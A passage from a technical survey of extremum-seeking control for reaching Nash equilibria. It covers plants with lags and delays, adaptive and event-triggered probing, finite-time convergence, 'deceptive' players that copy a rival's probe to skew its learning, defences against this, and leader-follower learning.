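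Zahedi and co-authors use an example from the 2012 paper in which the plant also links the players:

dz₁/dt = −4z₁ + z₁z₂ + x₁ and dz₂/dt = −4z₂ + x₂.

Once the plant has settled, the costs are x₁² − 1.5x₁x₂ + (5/32)x₁ for player 1 and x₂³ − 3x₁x₂ for player 2. Setting the derivative of each player's cost with respect to that player's action to zero gives two equilibria, (25/64, 5/8) and (1/64, 1/8). (The paper prints 26/64 for the first number, but player 2's condition requires x₁ = x₂².) Only the first equilibrium satisfies diagonal dominance. At the second, player 2's cost has curvature 0.75 in x₂, while its slope in x₂ changes by 3 per unit change in x₁, and gradient play leads the players away.

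### Faster probes for linear agents

Waiting for the plant slows learning. Krilašević and Grammatico (2019), in *An integral Nash equilibrium control scheme*, avoid some of the wait for agents with the dynamics dz_i/dt = −z_i + B_i x_i, where B_i is a fixed matrix. The cost J_i responds late to an action, but its rate of change responds at once, because x_i appears directly in the equation for dz_i/dt. Each agent therefore fits dJ_i/dt = θ₀ + θ₁x_i by running regression, as in their 2020 scheme for shared limits, and uses θ₁ as its slope. It then updates its guess by du_i/dt = −θ₁/τ_i, where a larger τ_i means slower learning.

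The theorem covers games that are strongly monotone in the settled costs. If every τ_i is large enough, the agents converge to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium whose size is proportional to the square of the largest probing amplitude. One assumption is too strong as written. It requires an agent's own slope to vanish only at the equilibrium, but the slope vanishes along the agent's whole reaction curve. This is also true in the paper's simulation, which still converges.

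That simulation has three agents, each with a lag of one unit, and a game that is strongly monotone but not diagonally dominant. The new scheme used probes of amplitude 0.5 at frequencies of 40, 50 and 60. The rule of Frihauf and colleagues, with filters added, needed an amplitude of 5 at frequencies of 90, 100 and 110 to learn about as fast. These frequencies are far too high for the theory behind the older rule to apply, because the plant delays the probes by almost a quarter of a cycle. The rule works here largely because its high-pass filters shift the signal forward by about 63 degrees. The comparison shows that the new scheme tolerates fast probing, but leaves open how the older rule would perform with slow probes.

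Learning can still be too fast for the plant, even if the agents know their slopes exactly. With equal values of τ in this game, the agents' errors start to grow when τ falls below about 2.1. The cause is the part of the game that makes players circle the equilibrium. A single agent with the same lag might overshoot, but it would always converge. Krilašević and Grammatico also left out a proportional term, which lets the action respond directly to the slope and speeds up the single-agent version of their scheme. They observed that even a small proportional term may cause instability in games.

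### What a delay does to gradient play

A pure delay is harder to handle than a lag. Suppose that the cost measured at time t reflects the action played at time t − D. The delay causes two separate problems. One is the factor cos ωD in the slope estimate, which a player that knows D can remove by shifting a sine wave. The other is that the corrected slope is still the slope at the guess the player held D units ago, so the averaged error follows

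de/dt = −λe(t − D),

where λ is the rate at which the error would decay without a delay.

The player now corrects an error that it may already have removed. If λD is above about 0.37, the player overshoots. The overshoots stop dying out when the equation has a solution e = cos Ωt, an oscillation of constant size. The derivative of this e is −Ω sin Ωt, and the right-hand side is −λ cos(Ωt − ΩD). The two are equal for all t only if Ω = λ and ΩD = π/2 (or a later repeat of that angle). The system therefore becomes unstable once λD exceeds π/2, about 1.57.

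In the duopoly with equal gains, errors in opposite directions decay at the rate 15k and errors in the same direction at 5k. A delay destabilises the faster component first. With k = 0.01 and the same delay for both firms, the prices swing ever more widely once the delay exceeds 10.5. The firms could tolerate a delay of 20 by lowering k below 0.0052. Learning more slowly is the simplest remedy and requires no prediction. But the firms do not know the curvatures that determine the limit on k, and long delays force them to learn very slowly.

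### Predicting the present slope

In *Extremum Seeking Control*, Oliveira derives a faster remedy that lets a player with a known, constant delay work out its present slope. The remedy has three steps for a single player with a quadratic cost.

1. The player adds its probe early, playing x(t) = u(t) + a sin ω(t + D). After the delay, the measured cost contains a sin ωt. Multiplying the cost by (2/a) sin ωt then gives, on average, g(t) = J″e(t − D), the correct slope at the old guess.
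2. To estimate its curvature J″, the player multiplies the same measured cost by −(8/a²) cos 2ωt, which is the multiplier given earlier in another form. It works because squaring the probe produces an oscillation at twice its frequency.
3. The player integrates its own past rate of change, du/dt, over the last D units of time. The integral is simply u(t) − u(t − D), the distance the guess has moved since the action that produced the current measurement. Multiplying this distance by the curvature and adding it to g(t) gives the slope at the present guess.

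Suppose the cost is (x − 2)² and the player is now measuring the cost of an action it took when its guess was 6. Its guess is now 5. The slope at the old guess is 8. The guess has moved by −1 and the curvature is 2, so the present slope is 8 − 2 = 6, which is correct. The player uses this value in its update and passes the update through a fast low-pass filter, which the proof requires. After the first D units of time, the averaged error decays as if there were no delay.

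Oliveira and colleagues applied the method to a duopoly in which the two firms' actions have different delays. Firm 1's old slope is now

H₁₁e₁(t − D₁) + H₁₂e₂(t − D₂).

To bring it fully up to date, firm 1 would need H₁₂ and firm 2's recent moves. It can measure only H₁₁, the diagonal term, because measuring H₁₂ would require its rival's frequency and phase. Its averaged update is therefore

du₁/dt = −k₁(H₁₁e₁(t) + H₁₂e₂(t − D₂)),

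with its own effect up to date and its rival's effect still late.

The proof treats the late term as a disturbance and uses a small-gain theorem, under which two stable systems remain stable when connected if each passes on little enough of what it receives from the other. Oliveira and co-authors therefore multiply the cross effects by ε and assume ε is small enough, without giving a threshold. Firms that start close enough to the equilibrium then end up within a distance of order a + 1/ω of it.

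This assumption may be stronger than necessary. In the averaged equations with a very fast filter, diagonal dominance is sufficient. The argument is the same as without a delay, but applied to the largest error over the recent past. For the original duopoly with k = 0.01 and delays of 20, prediction stabilises a market that would otherwise be unstable, but an error common to both prices would decay at a rate of 0.022 instead of the full 0.05.

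The published simulations have delays of 20 and 15. With ε = 0.5 the prices reach the equilibrium of 30.67 and 22.67, and with ε = 0.1 they reach 25.81 and 16.29. Under the uncompensated rule of 2012, tested at ε = 1, the prices diverge. This is a poor test of prediction, partly because ε differs and partly because firm 2's slope estimate had the wrong sign. Firm 2 probed at 22 radians per second with a delay of 15 seconds, and cos(22 × 15) is −0.99, so the prices would have diverged even if using old slopes had been harmless. A fairer comparison would have corrected the phase in both cases.

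A firm must know its delay accurately. Firm 1 probed at 26.75 radians per second, so by the same arithmetic an error of 0.06 seconds in its 20-second delay, or 0.3 per cent, is enough to eliminate the slope signal. Slower probing allows a larger error. The curvature estimate is also sensitive to noise, because its multiplier is 8/a². At firm 1's amplitude of 0.075, an error of 1 in measured profit can change the momentary curvature estimate by about 1,400, whereas the true value is 10.

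A delay line is a simple system spread out in space, since each action travels along the line before it has an effect. The mathematics of delays therefore also applies to other systems of this kind, and Oliveira and Krstić have extended extremum seeking to those governed by heat and wave equations.

### Letting the probe die out

Players who have reached equilibrium still pay for their probing. Zahedi and colleagues adapt each amplitude so that it shrinks to zero, and they apply this to games with a plant. Player i's amplitude follows

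da_i/dt = −r_i a_i + b_i r_i(π_i − n_i),

where π_i is its payoff and n_i is a running average of that payoff. A payoff well above its average makes the player probe widely, and in this scheme a wider probe also means faster learning. As the payoff levels off, the amplitude decays at the rate r_i.

In the theorem, players who start near a stable equilibrium converge to it exponentially, without lasting oscillation. The assumptions are diagonal dominance, suitable frequencies, and amplitudes that change more slowly than everything else. But the averaged equations have a resting point wherever the amplitude is zero and the payoff equals its running average, whatever the player's action, so a player whose probe dies out early stops short of equilibrium. Zahedi and co-authors acknowledge this in a remark and recommend a large initial amplitude.

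A large initial amplitude reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the total learning from a fading probe is still limited. If the error initially shrinks five times as fast as the amplitude, a fraction e^(−5) of the initial error, less than 1 per cent, remains permanently. That may be accurate enough, but the system does not converge to the equilibrium.

In the simulation, the players in the example with two equilibria start from guesses of 0.25 and 0.9 and approach the stable equilibrium faster than under the usual rule. The settings do not follow the theory closely. The amplitudes adapt faster than the running averages, although the proof requires the opposite. The probing frequencies are 2 and 3, while the plant responds at a rate of about 4, so it does not settle between oscillations. Player 2's probe affects its payoff both directly and through player 1's part of the plant,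 with different lags. A linearised calculation suggests that even with very small probes, the guesses would balance at about 0.37 and 0.60, not at the equilibrium values of 0.39 and 0.625.

A player who has stopped probing can also miss later changes. If the equilibrium drifts slowly, the payoff stays close to its running average and the amplitude stays close to zero. A sudden rise in payoff restarts the probe, but a sudden fall can make the amplitude negative, which reverses the direction of learning until the running average catches up.

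### Updating only when the slope has changed

Players on a shared communication network may want to send fewer messages. Rodrigues and colleagues proposed a rule for this in their 2024 paper on the duopoly and extended it to any number of players in 2025. Each player keeps using its last transmitted slope estimate until the gap between that estimate and the current one exceeds a fraction σ_i of the current one. It then transmits the current estimate. Between updates, the player's guess moves at a constant speed. The player still measures its cost and adds its sine wave continuously, so the scheme reduces only the number of updates.

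The rule works because an old estimate within this tolerance lies between 1 − σ_i and 1 + σ_i times the current slope. If σ_i is below one, the player never moves in the wrong direction. In a diagonally dominant game, the largest averaged error then shrinks at least 1 − σ times as fast as is guaranteed for continuous updating, where σ is the largest tolerance. Rodrigues and colleagues give a different proof that requires σ to be below a bound that depends on the unknown curvatures. They prove that players with quadratic payoffs who start near the equilibrium converge exponentially to within a distance of order a + 1/ω of it.

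They also derive a minimum time between updates, to rule out infinitely many updates in a finite time, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. Solving the integral in the 2024 paper gives

τ_min = σ/((1 + σ)|HK|),

where K contains the gains and |HK| measures how quickly the slopes can change. (The 2025 paper prints a different formula, in which the minimum time grows as the tolerance shrinks, but its own differential equation leads to the one above.) With the stated duopoly settings, the minimum is about 0.008 seconds.

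This bound applies to all the players' slopes taken together, so it can fail for a single player whose slope passes through zero while its rival is still moving. The permitted gap then shrinks to zero with the slope, and the number of updates grows without limit just before the crossing. In the simulated duopoly, firm 2's averaged slope must cross zero in this way because firm 1 starts at 50 and firm 2 starts at its equilibrium price. Adding a small fixed tolerance to the proportional one would prevent the unlimited updates but slightly increase the final error.

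In the duopoly simulation, with tolerances of 0.85 and 0.95, the firms made 549 and 569 updates in 250 seconds, roughly one every 0.45 seconds. The 2025 simulation had four firms and lasted 300 seconds.

| Firm | Tolerance σ | Updates | Mean time between updates (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 246 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 800 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 133 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 310 | 0.97 |

The firms in both simulations came close to their equilibrium prices. The update counts probably depend on smoothing that the published equations leave out. In those equations, a firm's slope estimate is its whole profit times (2/a) sin ωt. When profit is positive, this estimate changes sign twice per oscillation, and each change must trigger an update. Firm 1 in the duopoly completed about 1,074 oscillations, so it should have made more than 2,000 updates rather than 549.

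### Reaching equilibrium in a finite time

Exponential convergence never quite ends, since the error shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding-Mode Nash Equilibrium Seeking for a Quadratic Duopoly Game*, replaced the slope in the update by its sign. In terms of costs, each firm follows

du_i/dt = −K_i sign(g_i),

so it always moves at the speed K_i, however steep the slope. Like the rule that puts the cost inside a cosine, this limits how fast the guess can change.

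The averaged system reaches equilibrium in finite time if H₁₁K₁ − |H₁₂|K₂ and H₂₂K₂ − |H₂₁|K₁ are both positive. The time is at most the initial length of the slope vector divided by the smaller of these differences. The simulated duopoly has K₁ = K₂ = 0.6 and starts at prices of 50 and 36.67. The initial slopes are 66.7 and −33.3, so the slope vector has length 74.5. Both differences are 3, which gives an upper bound of about 25 seconds. Solving the averaged equations directly gives 11.1 seconds. Firm 1 lowers its price steadily by 0.6 per second, while firm 2 first raises its price to meet its reaction curve and then follows the curve down.

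The proof is weak where it passes from the real rule to its average, because it replaces the mean of the sign with the sign of the mean, and these can be very different. As long as firm 1 makes a profit, the raw estimate (2/a)J₁ sin ωt has the same sign as the sine. That sign is positive half the time and negative half the time, whatever the slope, so the firm learns nothing. The rule can work only if the firm removes the constant part of its profit or smooths the estimate before taking the sign. The equations contain no filter for this, although the simulated prices do converge. In any case, the result guarantees only that the real players converge to a neighbourhood of order a + 1/ω.

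The settling time in this scheme also grows with the initial distance. Fixed-time stability is stronger, since it gives one time limit for all starting points. Take a single error that follows

de/dt = −sign(e)(|e|^½ + |e|^(3/2)).

The larger power dominates when e is large and brings it down quickly from any distance. The smaller power dominates near zero and finishes the job, where a rate proportional to e would keep slowing down. The error reaches zero within π units of time even if it starts at a billion. More generally, suppose that a measure V of the error satisfies dV/dt ≤ −c₁V^p − c₂V^q, with p between 0 and 1 and q above 1. The settling time is then at most

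1/(c₁(1 − p)) + 1/(c₂(q − 1)),

which is 4 in this example.

*A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, December 2025) gives such a limit for potential games played through a plant. The plant must already settle in a fixed time when the actions are constant, and a small-gain condition restricts how strongly the plant and the players may disturb each other. This condition replaces the separation of time scales, so the players do not have to wait for the plant to settle. Tang and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, this is the first fixed-time result for Nash equilibrium seeking with a plant in the loop.

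The players in this scheme need gradients, which they calculate from a model and live measurements of the plant, so measured costs alone are not enough. A firm that sees only its profit would have to estimate its gradient by probing, and the usual method requires learning to be slow compared with the probe. The fractional power would also magnify small errors in the estimate. Near equilibrium, a gradient error of 0.0001 would enter a square-root update as 0.01.

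## Players who exploit another player's probing, 2024 to 2026

If both firms in the duopoly probe at the same frequency, each mistakes the combined effect of both prices for the effect of its own price. In 2024 Tang and colleagues showed that a firm can deliberately cause this mistake in its rival alone and profit from it.

A firm that exploits its rival's probing is called deceptive, and the rival is called oblivious. The deceptive firm varies its own price in a pattern that misleads the rival's learning rule, without tampering with the rival's measurements or software.

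### Copying the rival's sine wave

Suppose firm 2 knows the frequency and phase of firm 1's probe. Firm 1 follows the usual rule and plays x₁ = u₁ + a sin ω₁t. Firm 2 adds a multiple δ of firm 1's sine to its own probe:

x₂ = u₂ + a(sin ω₂t + δ sin ω₁t).

Write s₁ and s₂ for the two sines. To first order, firm 1's cost is

J₁(x) ≈ J₁(u) + a s₁ ∂J₁/∂x₁ + a(s₂ + δs₁) ∂J₁/∂x₂.

Firm 1 multiplies this cost by (2/a)s₁. The square of s₁ has mean ½, while s₁ and s₁s₂ have mean zero, so on average firm 1 measures

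∂J₁/∂x₁ + δ ∂J₁/∂x₂.

Firm 2 multiplies its own cost by (2/a)s₂. The copied sine then appears only in the product s₁s₂, which averages to zero. Firm 2 therefore still learns its correct slope, ∂J₂/∂x₂, while firm 1 learns the wrong one.

In the duopoly, firm 1 loses five customers if it raises its price by 1 while firm 2's price stays fixed. With δ = 0.8, firm 2's price rises by 0.8 at the same time, and firm 1 loses only one customer. Its customers seem much more loyal than they are, so it charges too much.

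Setting the false slope to zero gives firm 1 a new reaction curve, while firm 2 keeps its old one:

x₁ = (x₂ + 50 − 30δ)/(2 − δ) and x₂ = (x₁ + 30)/2.

As δ changes, firm 1's line turns about the point (30, 10), where ∂J₁/∂x₁ and ∂J₁/∂x₂ are both zero. In some other quadratic games, no point makes both derivatives zero, and the line shifts sideways. Tang and colleagues call the stable point where the players now settle a deceptive Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly, this point is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which firm 1 sells 2.5δ(x₁ − 30) more units than it really does.

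### A target profit of 1,000

Firm 2 does not need to work out a good value of δ. It chooses a target for its profit, here 1,000, and lets an integrator adjust δ:

dδ/dt = ε(1,000 − firm 2's profit).

As long as the profit is below the target, δ rises. Solving the two reaction curves shows where this leads:

x₁ = 30 + 40/(3 − 2δ) and x₂ = 30 + 20/(3 − 2δ).

Firm 2 then earns 2,000/(3 − 2δ)². This equals 1,000 when 3 − 2δ = √2, so δ settles at 0.7929, as the paper reports.

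| | Nash equilibrium | Deceptive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 43.33 | 58.28 |
| Firm 2's price | 36.67 | 44.14 |
| Firm 1's sales | 67 | 29 |
| Firm 2's sales | 33 | 71 |
| Firm 1's profit | 889 | 828 |
| Firm 2's profit | 222 | 1,000 |

Firm 1's profit falls by only 7 per cent, because its higher margin makes up for most of the lost customers. The harm is greater than this suggests, because firm 1 could earn 1,457 by charging 47.07, its best price against a rival who charges 44.14. Firm 1 has little reason to suspect anything, since its price has settled and its measured slope is zero.

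The simulated prices and profits oscillate before they settle. The theory assumes that δ changes slowly compared with the prices, but with the published settings (k = 0.03 and |ε| = 0.001) it changes much faster than that. Linearising the averaged equations gives swings with a period of about 12 seconds, each a little over a third as large as the one before. Tang and colleagues prove separately that when the firms' marginal costs are equal, the averaged system is locally stable for every positive ε. They also propose a version in which δ responds to the current profit gap as well as to its accumulated sum. This damps the swings, which might otherwise reveal the deceiver.

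### Which targets the deceiver can reach

The general theorem assumes that the honest game has a single Nash equilibrium, which gradient play approaches exponentially from anywhere. The deceiver's target must also be attainable, meaning that some value δ* meets three conditions:

- With δ held at δ*, the averaged equations have exactly one resting point, and it is stable.
- The deceiver's payoff at that point equals the target.
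- After a small disturbance, the integrator brings δ back to δ*.

The designer chooses a small enough ε, then a small enough value of a, and then a large enough ω. If the players start close enough, their guesses and δ converge exponentially to within a distance of order a + 1/ω of the deceptive equilibrium and δ*.

In the duopoly, the averaged equations are stable for every δ below 1.5, and the formula for firm 2's profit grows without limit as δ approaches 1.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that a greedy deceiver can attain any profit it likes, but the demand model limits firm 2's profit to 2,000. Firm 2 earns this at δ = 1, where the prices are 70 and 50 and it sells to all 100 customers. Any higher profit would require firm 1 to sell a negative number of units.

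In other games the limit appears in the formulas themselves. Take

J₁ = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2.5x₂² + 4x₁ + 2x₂,

J₂ = 3.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + x₁ + 6x₂.

Player 2's cost is 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. Player 2 can lower it to −4.83 by deceiving player 1, with δ = 0.56. If it aims for −6, its cost stays above the target, so δ keeps rising, and the averaged equations become unstable once δ passes 1.67. The deceiver does not know the game, so it cannot tell in advance which targets are safe. In the journal version of their paper, Tang and colleagues write only that a deceptive equilibrium "may" be better for the deceiver.

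For some games the deceiver can at least be sure that a gain exists. Suppose each of two players has a cost made up of a strongly convex function of its own action and a product of the two actions, and the game is strongly monotone. If the victim's equilibrium action is not zero, the deceiver's cost falls steadily as δ moves away from zero in one of the two directions, at least within a range that keeps the game strongly monotone. The deceiver can find the right direction by trial. In the paper's example,

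J₁ = x₁⁴ + x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and J₂ = e^(x₂) + x₂² + 1.1x₁x₂,

and δ = −0.22 lowers player 2's cost from about 0.640 to 0.605. If δ is below −1, the cost that player 1 in effect minimises can have two separate dips, and the players may then have several resting points.

### Victims who are immune and victims who gain

If ∂J₁/∂x₂ is zero at the Nash equilibrium, copying the probe does not move the equilibrium, because player 1's false slope is also zero there for every δ.

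For quadratic games, Tang and colleagues give a stronger condition that leaves the victim's whole reaction curve unchanged. The slopes ∂J₁/∂x₁ and ∂J₁/∂x₂ must be proportional. For example, if J₁ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 7)²/6, the slope in x₂ is always a third of the slope in x₁, so adding δ times the slope in x₂ only multiplies player 1's slope by 1 + δ/3.

Subtracting x₂ from this cost removes the immunity, although player 1's honest reaction curve and the Nash equilibrium stay the same. Conversely, a designer could protect a player by adding a term that depends only on the rival's action. Few games are immune by chance, and the duopoly is not immune for any strength of customer preference. In a larger game, a player whose own reaction curve is immune can still suffer if another player is deceived.

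Deception can also help the victim. In the duopoly, the profit of the deceived firm 1 at first rises with δ and reaches 1,000 at δ = 0.5, where the prices are 50 and 40 and firm 2 earns 500. At δ = 0.75 firm 1's profit is back to 889, its level without deception, and firm 2 also earns 889. Any profit target for firm 2 between 222 and 889 benefits both firms, at their customers' expense. Tang and colleagues call this benevolent deception, but firm 2 sees only its own profit and cannot tell where the benevolent range ends. In general, such a range exists if a small shift of the equilibrium in the right direction raises the payoffs of both the deceiver and the other players.

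If each firm copies the other's sine, both can do well. With targets of 1,200 for firm 1 and 1,800 for firm 2, their multipliers settle at 0.459 and 0.848. Their prices are then about 69.8 and 55.8, and customers pay 60 per unit on average instead of 41. The averaged prices are stable only if (2 − δ₁)(2 − δ₂) is greater than one. If both multipliers are one, the prices rise for ever, as they do when two honest firms probe at the same frequency and in phase.

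### Markets with more than two firms

*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extended the analysis to any number of firms with different gains and probing amplitudes. R_i measures customers' resistance to buying product i, so 1/R_i measures the product's desirability. A firm deceived by firm k sets its price as if the desirability of product k were (1 − δ)/R_k. The distortion, δ/R_k, is larger when the deceiver's product is more desirable.

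The averaged prices are stable whenever |δ|, the length of the vector of all the deceivers' multipliers, is below one. If |δ| is below two and the equations have a unique solution, that solution is a true Nash equilibrium of the game that the victims appear to be playing. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the three-firm example, firm 1 deceives firm 3 and aims for a profit of 1,200. The paper reports that firm 1 earns 951 without deception and that δ ends at 2.486. These figures use a coefficient of 2.18 for firm 3's own price, but the paper's formula gives 1.93. With the correct coefficient, firm 1 earns 1,071 without deception and needs a δ of only about 1.09 to reach 1,200. Firm 3 then raises its price from 54.9 to 62.0. This is another benevolent case, because firm 3's profit also rises, from about 602 to 616.

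### From an exact frequency to a faint correlation

In the 2024 scheme, the deceiver must reproduce the victim's sinusoidal probing signal. If the phase is off by φ, the false term shrinks to δ cos φ ∂J₁/∂x₂. The term vanishes when the error is a quarter cycle. When the error is somewhat larger, the term changes sign, and the integrator moves δ in the wrong direction unless the deceiver changes the sign of ε.

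An error in firm 2's estimate of firm 1's frequency makes the phase drift. In the simulated duopoly, the slowest part of the prices' error decays at about 0.08 per second, so firm 2 must know firm 1's frequency of 7,878 radians per second to better than one part in 100,000, or keep correcting the phase.

Firm 2's sales depend on firm 1's price, so firm 1's sine shows up in firm 2's profit. Firm 2 can look for the sine's frequency and phase there without spying on firm 1. Tang and colleagues compare the probe to the secret key of an encryption scheme, since a player uses the same signal to put information into its cost and to get it out again. A pure sine makes a poor key because anyone who has identified it can predict it from then on.

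Random probes are harder to copy. Tang and colleagues' 2025 paper on random probing assumes that the deceiver measures the victim's random signal in real time and also knows its amplitude and the function that turns it into a probe. The averaging then works as before, and player 1 again measures ∂J₁/∂x₁ + δ ∂J₁/∂x₂. The paper's theorem covers quadratic games with diagonal dominance and gives the same kind of local, probabilistic guarantee as the theorem for honest players with random probes. The deceiver's cost ends up close to its target.

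They tested this on the game in which player 2 can lower its cost to −4.83 at best. Player 2 aims for a cost of −2 and reaches it with the multiplier δ = 0.199. Player 1's cost rises from −1 to about −0.06. The paper also gives an explicit safe range for δ, which in this game is between −⅓ and ⅓.

A small delay in the measurement weakens the deception but does not prevent it, because a fluctuating signal is correlated with its recent values. Player 1's signal in this example has a correlation time of 0.0005, so a measurement that arrives 0.0005 late keeps about 37 per cent of its correlation with the current signal.

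In October 2026 Tang and colleagues dropped the need for an accurate measurement. They studied players who act in rounds and follow the bandit rule, with a random direction μ_i as the probe. Write r for the probing radius, to keep it apart from δ above. Before each round's costs appear, player 2 receives a signal

Θ₁ = Λμ₁ + w,

where the random matrix Λ distorts the victim's direction and w is noise. Both are bounded and independent of the directions drawn in that round. Player 2 then plays

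u₂ + rμ₂ + crΘ₁.

The case of a single price shows why an unreliable signal is enough. Firm 1 tosses a coin and charges r more after heads and r less after tails. After heads, firm 2's price is higher by crΛ, and after tails it is lower by the same amount. The noise w has the same distribution after either result, so it does not bias firm 1's comparison. What remains is the average of Λ, written Γ. For actions with several components, player 1's estimate has the mean

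∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁,

apart from an error of order r, which honest players have too. The false term cΓᵀ∇₂J₁ does not shrink with the probing radius.

Suppose firm 2 guesses firm 1's coin correctly 60 per cent of the time. Then Γ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and c = 3.96 produces the same false slope as δ = 0.7929. If r is 0.5, the wider swings in firm 2's price cost it about 20 per round, little compared with the 778 it gains. A signal that arrives in only some rounds works the same way, since missing half the rounds only halves Γ.

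The game as player 1 perceives it remains strongly monotone if

κ − |c| L₁₂ ‖Γ‖ > 0.

Here κ is the strong monotonicity constant of the honest game, L₁₂ limits how fast ∇₂J₁ can change, and ‖Γ‖ is the largest factor by which Γ stretches a vector. In the duopoly κ and L₁₂ are both 5, so the condition holds for any |cΓ| below one.

Under this condition, the players need on the order of d²/ε² rounds to approach the deceptive equilibrium with a mean-square error of ε, where d is the total number of action components. This is the same order as for honest players approaching the Nash equilibrium. A larger c worsens the constants in the bound and requires player 2 to keep its guess further from the edge of its permitted range.

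The deceiver can shift the Nash equilibrium if the equilibrium lies inside the permitted range and Γᵀ∇₂J₁ is not zero there. It can gain from the shift only if its own cost depends on the victim's action. If the slopes also meet a further condition, some small c, positive or negative, lowers the deceiver's cost.

In the simulation, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and a player's cost of using a resource is higher when the other uses it too. Player 2 receives a noisy signal in 75 per cent of rounds and uses c = 0.8. When player 1 tries a higher demand, player 2's demand tends to rise in the same round, so player 1 overestimates the cost of its own demand. Player 1 therefore cuts its demand from (0.67, 2) to (0.48, 1.44), and player 2 raises its demand from (2.67, 1) to (2.76, 1.26). Player 2's cost falls by 1.15, while player 1's rises by about 0.77.

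### How realistic is the leak?

Many firms post their prices publicly, so a rival who can react before the victim has measured its profit does not need access to the victim's software. The October 2026 paper allows for this case, because a noisy reading of the action actually played also serves as a signal.

The economists Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms, each facing the demand 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′, where p is the firm's own price and p′ its rival's. Costs are zero, the Nash price is 0.40, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.80. When one firm learned from its own profit and the other reacted by simply matching its price in real time, prices ended up at about 0.80.

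Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explain the underlying bias. If past prices moved together perfectly, a firm that ignores its rival estimates that raising its price by 1 lowers its demand by only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 units. A deceiver with δ = 1 would cause exactly the same error, so a firm that matches prices can mislead its rival without knowing anything about probing.

Probes can become correlated when neither firm watches the other. In the main simulations of Hansen and colleagues, both firms ran a bandit algorithm that always tries the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit and has almost no randomness of its own. When profits contained little noise, the two firms tended to experiment with similar prices at the same time, and long-run prices rose above the Nash level, in some cases to about 0.80. In 69 per cent of these runs, the two prices ended within one cent of each other.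 With very noisy profits, this happened in only 3 per cent of runs, and prices stayed near 0.40. Prices also stayed near 0.40 at every noise level when each firm picked its experimental prices independently at random.

The simulations show that correlated experiments raise prices, but they do not test the deception theorems, because the algorithms use a quite different learning rule from extremum seeking. There is no evidence that firms deliberately exploit such correlations. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that only 2.4 per cent of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that took rivals' prices into account.

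### Defences and the case for private exploration

The false slope depends on Γ, so a victim can protect itself by making the leaked signal useless in the current round. Tang and colleagues simulated three ways to do this:

- The deceiver receives each signal one round late.
- The victim flips the sign of its probe with probability ½ after the leak.
- The victim draws a new probe after the leak.

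In all three cases the players returned to a neighbourhood of the honest equilibrium.

Flipping or redrawing the probe helps if the leak comes from the victim's software, because the deceiver then learns a plan that the victim no longer follows. It does not help against a rival who watches the price, which reveals the final probe. Against such a rival, the victim has to measure its profit before the rival can react, or the market has to make both firms commit to their prices simultaneously. A delay protects only players whose probes are unpredictable, because a deceiver can extrapolate a predictable probe such as a sine wave.

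A player who uses sine waves could also reveal the deception by changing its frequency from time to time. At the deceptive equilibrium of the duopoly, firm 1 measures a slope of zero at its old frequency, but it would measure the true slope, 112, at a new frequency that firm 2 does not yet know. Firm 2 could search its own profit for the new frequency, so firm 1 would have to keep changing frequency. The simulations do not include a deceiver who adapts to a defence, and Tang and colleagues leave a thorough study of defences to future work.

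Tang and colleagues argue that private and independent exploration, which researchers usually treat as a technical assumption, is a security requirement wherever agents learn by random trial, including in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their theorem covers only two-player, strongly monotone games and one way of estimating slopes, with a remark on how to extend it to more players. The mechanism is more general, because any agent that attributes changes in its payoff to its own random variations will misjudge their effect if other agents' actions vary in step with them. An agent that observes the others' actions could correct for this, unless those actions move perfectly with its own.

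Such a correlation can also arise by accident. If two firms bought the same pricing program and started it with the same random seed, their probes would be identical, and each firm would mislead the other.

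## How learning speeds turn rivals into leader and follower, 2026

A deceiver misleads its rival by moving in step with the rival's probe. A player that responds quickly enough also moves in step with the probe, even if it doesn't know anyone is probing. Suppose firm 2 adjusts its price to every small change in firm 1's price before firm 1 finishes its oscillation. Firm 1's profit figures then include firm 2's reaction, so firm 1 learns how much it gains from a higher price once firm 2's response is taken into account.

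This is how a leader reasons in a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader chooses x₁ first, and the follower plays its best response h(x₁). At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the x₁ that minimises its cost, J_L(x₁, h(x₁)). *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ratto, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proved that two probing players can end up close to such an equilibrium without being assigned roles, with the slower learner as the leader.

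### One pair of equations, two equilibria

Both players use the rule with bounded speed, which puts the measured cost inside a cosine. The leader measures its cost, J_L, and the follower measures its cost, J_F. For player i, ω_i is again the probing frequency, and the product α_ik_i sets the learning speed.

Ratto and colleagues call the scheme nested extremum seeking, because the follower's fast loop runs inside the leader's slow one. Earlier work had shown that the same equations, with constants of different sizes, lead to a Nash equilibrium.

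If the follower hardly moves during one oscillation of the leader's probe, the leader measures the partial derivative ∂J_L/∂x₁, as in every scheme for Nash equilibria. If the follower keeps to its best response throughout the oscillation, x₂ moves by h′(x₁) for every unit that x₁ moves. The leader then measures the total derivative

dJ_L/dx₁ = ∂J_L/∂x₁ + h′(x₁) ∂J_L/∂x₂.

The leader needs no information about the follower to obtain this derivative. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019), the leader instead calculates it from a formula and must know second derivatives of the follower's cost.

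The constants must satisfy

α₁k₁ ≪ ω₁ ≪ α₂k₂ ≪ ω₂,

where ≪ means "much smaller than". The first and last inequalities are the usual requirement that each player learn slowly compared with its own probe. The middle one is new: the follower must learn fast compared with the leader's probe. The proof simplifies the equations in three steps.

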